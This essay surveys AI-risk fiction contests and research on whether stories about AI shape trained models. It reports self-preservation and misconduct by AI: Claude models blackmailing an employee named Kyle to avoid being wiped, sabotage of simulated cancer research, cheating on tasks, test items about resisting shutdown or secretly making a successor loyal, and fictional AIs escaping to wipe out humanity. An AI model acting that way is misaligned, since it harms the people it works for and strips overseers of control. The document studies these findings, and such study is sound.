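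More than 2,500 people or teams entered the Future Vision XPRIZE, and the winner was *The Gifted*, by an independent filmmaker who works as Jeff Synthesized. Newsroom America's *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) describes a plot in which an 11-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice and personality in code, and something emerges across the town's networks that quietly takes care of everyone.

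In the film, a program that nobody approved is running on a whole town's computers, which will alarm anyone who has read Gwern's story about Clippy. The program is kind only because the filmmaker decided it would be. Yudkowsky's complaint about authors who choose their endings applies to happy films as well as to *The Terminator*. Google also has a commercial reason to prefer happy films, because it sells AI.

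The Protopian Prize's *The Fiction Contest*, also from 2026, asks for futures that are "neither flawless nor catastrophic" but somewhat better than the present. The novelist Karl Schroeder, one of the judges, writes in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like* that the prize is $5,000 and that one category is for stories about publicly minded AI. Other sponsors that year wanted fiction partly as training material for models. They included Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, whose *Selected Stories* contains six winners.

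### What FLI's judges rewarded

By 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had turned from hope to warning. Its contest that year, *Superintelligence Imagined*, invited entries in any medium that answered the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The judges cared most about how well an entry conveyed the risks, but they also wanted it to be scientifically accurate and easy to share.

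FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000, but the judges liked Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* so much that FLI added a grand prize of $20,000. In the film, the writers of a television series have to make a superintelligence the villain of the next season, and most of them don't see how it would work. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them, and they argue about why such a machine would turn against people.

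This is a clever solution to the brief because television writers would naturally ask what the villain wants and why nobody just switches it off, so they can raise a sceptical viewer's objections without sounding like a textbook. One judge praised the different points of view for this reason. Another singled out the film's examples, including a chess version of the paperclip maximizer. A winning work was therefore still using a variant of the paperclip example three years after Gertler's plea.

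Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, which won one of the $10,000 prizes, explains less. A president announces the Great Plan to an ecstatic audience, while the people who have to carry it out wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody may ask. One judge liked that the audience never learns what the plan is, which suits a story about following a machine that people can't understand. Another praised the range of risks it covers, from surveillance to climate change and inequality, and seems to have been judging it more as teaching material than as fiction.

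The video-maker Dr Waku won with an interview of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and thought Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. This is one of the few concrete claims about what prize money changed.

Every entry in the 2025 contest had to explore the main ideas of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre. The contest drew more than 300 entries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). Three of the five grand prizes went to games, one to an animated explainer and one to a short story. The story, Vaibhav Jain's *The Button*, is about an alignment researcher at a leading laboratory who is part of the race to build general AI and is terrified of winning it.

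| Contest | Who paid | Prize money | Entries | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum, 2021 | Centre for Effective Altruism and a donor | $24,000 | At least 44 | *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing* |
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | FLI | Up to $100,000 | 144 | Eight invented worlds |
| AI Fables, 2023 | Donors | $3,000 | 33 to 40 | *The King and the Golem* |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | FLI | $70,000 | Over 180 | *Writing Doom* |
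| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | FLI | Over $100,000 | Over 300 | Five works, including *The Button* |
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | Google, XPRIZE and Range Media Partners | $3.5 million, mostly to make the film | Over 2,500 | *The Gifted* |

None of these sponsors seems to have published any measurement of the effect on audiences, or a count of people who took up research because of a winning entry. They report the number of entries, countries and prizes.

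### Does paid fiction preach?

This charge is easiest to make against the 2025 contest, which was run fairly openly as an advertising campaign. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* told entrants that Aguirre himself would judge with his colleagues, and that entries should help the essay's ideas reach more people and motivate action. Someone who disagreed with the essay could still enter, but probably had little chance of winning. FLI also offered a $30 voucher for each new entrant someone referred.

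A brief can distort a work even when the artist agrees with it. In *Ctrl+Cmd*, a game that got an honourable mention in 2024, the player runs a technology company and balances AI research against its effects on society. One judge enjoyed it but noticed that almost every technological advance seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity, and couldn't work out why. A player who can't see why progress is bad, unlike someone buying processors in *Universal Paperclips*, has learned only what the designers think.

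The sponsors have answered the charge in different ways. Anna Yelizarova, who helped run the Future of Life Institute (FLI) worldbuilding contest, said "We're not trying to push utopia" in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). She wanted futures that people could work toward, because most imagined futures are dystopias. In a podcast series about the eight winners, FLI said it endorsed no single idea and asked listeners whether they would want to live in each world. For the 2024 contest, it included arguments against AI risk in the reading list and suggested that entrants answer them. Damon asked for fables that would help people understand the issues without moralizing.

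These answers are reasonable for the fables, where the winning story is about a question, and for the worlds, which conflicted with one another. They are weaker for the 2025 contest, which had only one essay and presented only one side.

Unpaid authors also preach, as jefftk noticed while enjoying HPMOR. Preaching may not make a work less persuasive, since the educational programmes in Rahmani and colleagues' review did about as well as the others. But people are unlikely to stay up late finishing a novel that reads like a leaflet, or to recommend it to friends.

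### Stories that are also forecasts

Some people write scenarios mainly to find out whether their own ideas make sense. AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is going, collected short, concrete histories of the future in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). One purpose was to check that abstract views, such as a belief that AI will cause extinction, could come true in at least one plausible story. In June 2021 Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo held an online workshop where people wrote these histories and criticized each other's. AI Impacts' *Vignettes workshop* says that participants did not need literary merit.

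There was no prize, but Kokotajlo's employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supported the work. He wrote the first half of his own scenario there. The scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), describes the coming years one at a time and imagines programs that repeatedly call a large language model with different prompts, which is roughly how today's AI agents work. Kokotajlo expected to be wrong about much of it. He asked anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021. The challenge is fair, because a vague forecast is hard to refute and its author rarely learns anything from it.

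Kokotajlo went to work at OpenAI and left in 2024. The scenario led to a much bigger project, *AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It tells the story, in short dated episodes, of an invented company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everybody. In the other, it slows down and people survive, but a very small group ends up with enormous power. Long supplements explain the forecasts behind the story, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it enjoyable.

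JD Vance, the US vice president, said he had read "AI 2027", and a video version by 80,000 Hours has had millions of views. No contest winner is known to have reached an audience like that.

*AI 2027* also attracted the sort of criticism that a plain story never gets. titotal, the physicist who had checked Yudkowsky's falling apple, went through the model behind its dates. The model tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, all the later ones together with it take

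T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

So if the first doubling takes four months, AI will be able to do tasks of any length within 40 months. The curve shoots up at that point almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start, so today's evidence about its abilities hardly affects the date. titotal thought this made the forecast look far more rigorous than it was. The authors accepted some of the criticism and replaced the model at the end of 2025.

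They have also changed their dates. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, a year later than the title. By late 2025 it was around 2030, and the new model put fully automated coding several years later than the old one had. In early 2026 the authors moved their estimates partway back toward the earlier dates. These revisions are to their credit, but the story still has the year in its title, and many of its readers will never see the corrections.

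Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took a different approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which reached the New York Times bestseller list. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it and slowly wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say real events would go differently and they are confident only of the ending. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's old essay on fictional evidence, and it makes the story hard to refute by disputing individual details.

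Several reviewers attacked the story anyway, including some who take the risk seriously. They disliked how heavily the plot depends on one AI becoming very capable all at once, which is the claim sceptics most want an argument for. The story can make a sudden takeover easier to imagine, but the argument that it is likely has to come from the other chapters.

There is no published count of people who went into research because of *AI 2027* or the book. Both are also recent. A student who read *AI 2027* and changed course the month it came out would have had about twenty months by the end of 2026, enough for a training programme and perhaps a first temporary post. Questions about both titles could be added to the next LessWrong census or to research fellowship applications with little effort.

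### Are accidental works better?

| | Accidental works | Contest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The author's own, and often mixed | The sponsor's, stated in the brief |
| Length | From one short story to 660,000 words | Usually one sitting, and at most 20 minutes for FLI in 2025 |
| Time to make them | Nine months for *Universal Paperclips*, five years for HPMOR | Often two or three months |
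| Who finds them | Fans of Harry Potter, ponies or clicker games | Mostly people who already follow the sponsor or the forum |
| Freedom | Complete, including a hero whom many readers can't stand | Whatever the brief and the judges allow |
| Known outcomes | Referral counts and testimony for HPMOR, very little for the rest | Prizes and entry counts |

*AI 2027* only partly resembles commissioned fiction. Its authors had a purpose and funding, but they set their own brief and wrote at whatever length they wanted.

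The difference in audience probably matters most. Someone who reads a long Harry Potter story because they like Harry Potter may never have heard of AI risk, while most people who open a prize-winning fable on the EA Forum already have. When Damon announced his contest, one reader worried that the stories would never leave the movement's own blogs. A writer who had won prizes in both the EA Forum and worldbuilding contests agreed that even winning stories don't circulate much by default. The writer suggested adapting something that had already gone viral, and now does this for the video channel Rational Animations. FLI seems to have noticed the problem. In 2025 it asked entrants for a distribution plan and offered $500 grants to carry out the good ones.

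The table is unfair to the contests, though, because it compares them with HPMOR and *Universal Paperclips*, which are famous because they succeeded. FanFiction.net, where HPMOR appeared, has hundreds of thousands of other Harry Potter stories. Hardly any of them have led anyone into a technical field, and nobody compares contest winners with those. A fair comparison would set every contest entry against every story or game about reasoning or AI that somebody made for fun since 2010, including those with very few readers or players.

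The contests haven't had many attempts either. Leaving out the XPRIZE, whose winning film doesn't exist yet, the ones in the table received about 700 entries. Suppose that one work in a thousand becomes a hit on the scale of HPMOR, whoever pays for it. The chance that 700 entries include no hit at all is then

0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

So contests could be just as good as accident at producing hits and still have nothing to show at this point. By the rule of three, 700 failures would rule out only a success rate above about 0.4%, and the true rate for unpaid fiction is surely far lower than that. (The entries also include infographics and videos, which compete with HPMOR only loosely.)

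The low rate is still a problem for sponsors. A foundation that wants the next HPMOR may have to pay for thousands of works that nobody remembers, and it will want to know within a year or two whether the money did any good. Yudkowsky enjoyed writing, so he could continue for years without knowing whether it did any good.

Contests may have a better chance with the people who enter them. FLI advised everyone in the 2025 contest to spend two or three hours on Aguirre's essay before starting, and said that newcomers to AI were welcome. Entrants then had to invent something based on the essay. This engages people with the arguments much more deeply than watching a ten-minute video does, and writing a story also had more effect than reading one in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments. If even 100 of the 300 or so entries came from people new to the subject, at least that many newcomers learned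 a good deal about AI risk, for about $1,000 of prize money each. FLI has their contact details and could ask what they are doing now.

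## Does fiction about AI change the models trained on it?

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including novels, film summaries and essays about AI. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict what comes next, so it also learns how AI characters usually behave. When somebody later tells the model that it is an AI assistant in a tense situation, it may act like the AI characters in those stories. Gwern used this idea in his story about Clippy, where HQU turns dangerous partly because it has read about a dangerous AI. The stories that drew people into alignment research could be making the research harder in the same way.

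Alex Turner, who credits HPMOR with leading him to the field, described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, posted under his forum name, TurnTrout (2025). Self-fulfilling misalignment is bad behaviour that a model learns from text predicting that models will behave badly. Turner's example was a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, so the worry applies to much of the writing on LessWrong as well as to fiction such as *The Terminator*.

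In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the idea still "pretty hypothetical". Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, puts the number of people studying it full-time at between one and ten.

### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) each, varying only the text about AI. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each.

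The first of the four models was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text, but without text about AI in general or hostile passages about other non-human minds, such as HAL 9000. The removed text made up about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of new documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages, film plots and other kinds of text.

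The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action was always a case of instrumental convergence, such as avoiding shutdown. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI that plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In the question, the model is asked to design a successor and has the option of secretly making it loyal to the model.

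| What the model trained on | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The new documents covered the same situations as about two thirds of the questions, so the model trained on good examples had more or less been prepared for those. It did just as well on the rest, which the documents didn't cover.

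Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model, at 45%, showed hardly any preference. Adding billions of tokens about bad AIs only raised the rate to chance level. The filtered model is better evidence for Turner's worry, because it shows that ordinary text about AI makes misaligned choices more common. But the filter removed news and research along with novels, so the experiment can't show how much of this effect comes from fiction.

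The test is also far from real behaviour, because the models chose between two written options and were not capable enough to carry out either. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Claude and the affair

Anthropic has studied a more dramatic failure in a much stronger model. In a simulated company, Claude read emails revealing that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Claude 4 models often responded with blackmail, as did models from other companies. Anthropic said the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

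In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the research behind this statement and make a more cautious claim. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test Claude was acting on its own with software tools. They think Claude had little relevant safety training to draw on, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. A related test about sabotaging cancer research supports this. The model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though the safety training applied only to the character called Claude.

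They then tried changing the stories. They had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described what the AI was thinking and feeling, to show the reasons for its actions as well as the actions themselves.

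Training on 14 million tokens of such stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. In a larger experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to a set of documents explaining the constitution, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

So fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but that doesn't show that fiction caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. The direct test would be to pretrain Claude again without the science fiction, but Kutasov and colleagues worked with models that had already finished pretraining. They write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, which is a reasonable guess, but the public statement sounds more certain than the evidence justifies.

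Stories also weren't the most data-efficient remedy. Three million tokens of chats in which Claude advises a *user* about an ethical dilemma worked as well as about 85 million tokens of practice on near copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why the stories helped, and acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares training on the old text to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in human history, with an occasional uplifting tale. The comparison fits the finding that adding good examples helps more than removing bad ones, but it leaves out the millions of stories about decent people that models have also trained on.

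### Huckleberry Finn's new companion

Hyperstition AI, which Aaron Silverbook co-founded, set out to supply the uplifting tales in bulk. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps to make itself true. Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, guessed that training text contained about a billion words of fiction about AI, 700 million of them about AIs that misbehave. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars. To match the 300 million words about good AIs, he would need

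300,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3,000 books

He thought this would cost around $7,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists a $5,000 award for about five thousand novels. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had recently helped write a sceptical post about self-fulfilling misalignment, pointing out that if the worry were correct, a million stories about good AIs would leave us in a very good position.

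Silverbook had language models write all of the books. Most retell plots in the public domain, because the models were bad at building a plot and knowing when to stop. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, his first progress report, he gives the example of a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". He describes the best of the prose as "nearly enjoyable to read".

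A second batch had 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who are always good to people, in settings such as Song dynasty China and the Great Depression. The plan was to give the beings a name no model had seen before, then tell a model that it was one of them, to sidestep everything it had absorbed about AIs. Each story also had to illustrate principles from Claude's constitution. This caused trouble because a story about minimizing existential risk needs somebody to cause the risk, and the obvious candidate was a villain like Doctor Apocalypse.

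Tice and colleagues tested both batches, using 5,219 of the novels and 28,872 of the stories. Both did far worse than the short documents about AIs making high-stakes choices. Silverbook's second report, *Special Persona Training*, calls the outcome "mildly positive", while the paper calls it negative. The two disagree less than those labels suggest. A model trained on the angel stories and told it was one of the angels made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, but it had also trained on filtered text. Filtering alone had cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the filter.

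Anthropic got a clear benefit from about 30 million tokens of stories, while 880 million tokens of Hyperstition's novels did little. Tice and colleagues suggest that novels spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story set on a Mississippi raft to a question about shutdown. Anthropic's stories concentrated on the AI's own reasoning, and Claude is a far more capable model. The tests also differed, so any of these factors could explain the gap.

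Silverbook is now "a bit more pessimistic about alignment fiction". He suspects the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy, but that training needs far more repetition. He suggests trying the AI equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers.

### Does later training wash it out?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has an interest in this question. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than anything a model absorbed in pretraining. In post-training, developers reward the behaviour they want and have the model practise on hard problems. Claude, for example, behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator, and even its faults, such as flattery, tend to come from what post-training rewarded.

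The group also discusses a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained Claude on invented articles reporting that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

Tice and colleagues' results support this only in part. They gave all four models the same post-training, then told each to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, when the bad documents came near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

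Their post-training was much simpler than leading companies' post-training, so the gap could shrink in a commercial model. At Anthropic, though, the benefit of the constitution documents remained after a further round of reinforcement learning.

A model can also pass tests after post-training and still have the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on code with security holes, which made them misbehave in general, and then on harmless conversations. The misbehaviour faded in ordinary tests but returned when the prompt resembled the original coding task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial data and found that more bad examples in pretraining could roughly double the spread of later misbehaviour on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but had little effect on the easiest. Neither experiment used fiction, and in the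 second, bad examples made up at least a third of the pretraining data, a far larger share than any novelist could contribute.

If the effect turns out to matter, developers can filter the stories out of the training data. Tice and colleagues' filter lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only about one percentage point. But a model that helps with alignment research has to know how AIs can go wrong, and filtering can remove that knowledge. Filters can also miss harmful stories. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that fiction can pass a data screen and still misalign a small model. Adding examples of AIs behaving well worked better than filtering, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added the examples only in the last tenth of pretraining.

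### Should a writer hold a story back?

Tice and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what one dark novel does. They added about 5.5 billion tokens about bad AIs, the equivalent of some 41,000 novels of 100,000 words. This raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on the matching questions and by nothing on the others. If every novel contributed equally, each would account for

6 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.00015 percentage points

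and less in a leading model, which trains on far more text. The AI Futures Project reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, calling anything it writes "a drop in the ocean".

The estimate is too low for a story that becomes famous, because models also train on the reviews, summaries and arguments people write about it. One question in the test already comes from *AI 2027*. But a story usually becomes famous by reaching many people, which is also when it gets the most people to think about the risk.

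Turner never asked anyone to stop writing. When he published his post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who released *AI 2027* a month later, asked him to add that people should still discuss openly how AI could go wrong. Turner at first called this too much defensive writing, but then added a warning in which he told readers to intervene on AI training and leave human conversations alone. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens.

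Another commenter on the post argued that the warnings were a mistake only if human text is perfectly safe to train on apart from the warnings themselves. If human text can't make a model misaligned, the warnings did no harm, and if ordinary human text is dangerous to train on, they were necessary. Even if the warnings were the only kind of dangerous text, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an AI turns on its crew, had already been out for decades.

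On this evidence, a writer with a good story about a dangerous AI should publish it. The companies that train models can filter the story out or add many better examples, and unlike the writer, they can see experimental results before they decide. A writer who still feels uneasy can ask web crawlers to skip the page, though some will ignore the request.

Inventing a name for the villain is probably also wise. The AI Futures Project reports one expert's view that text about a specific, real model is more concerning than text about AIs in general, because a later version of that model may take the description to be about itself.
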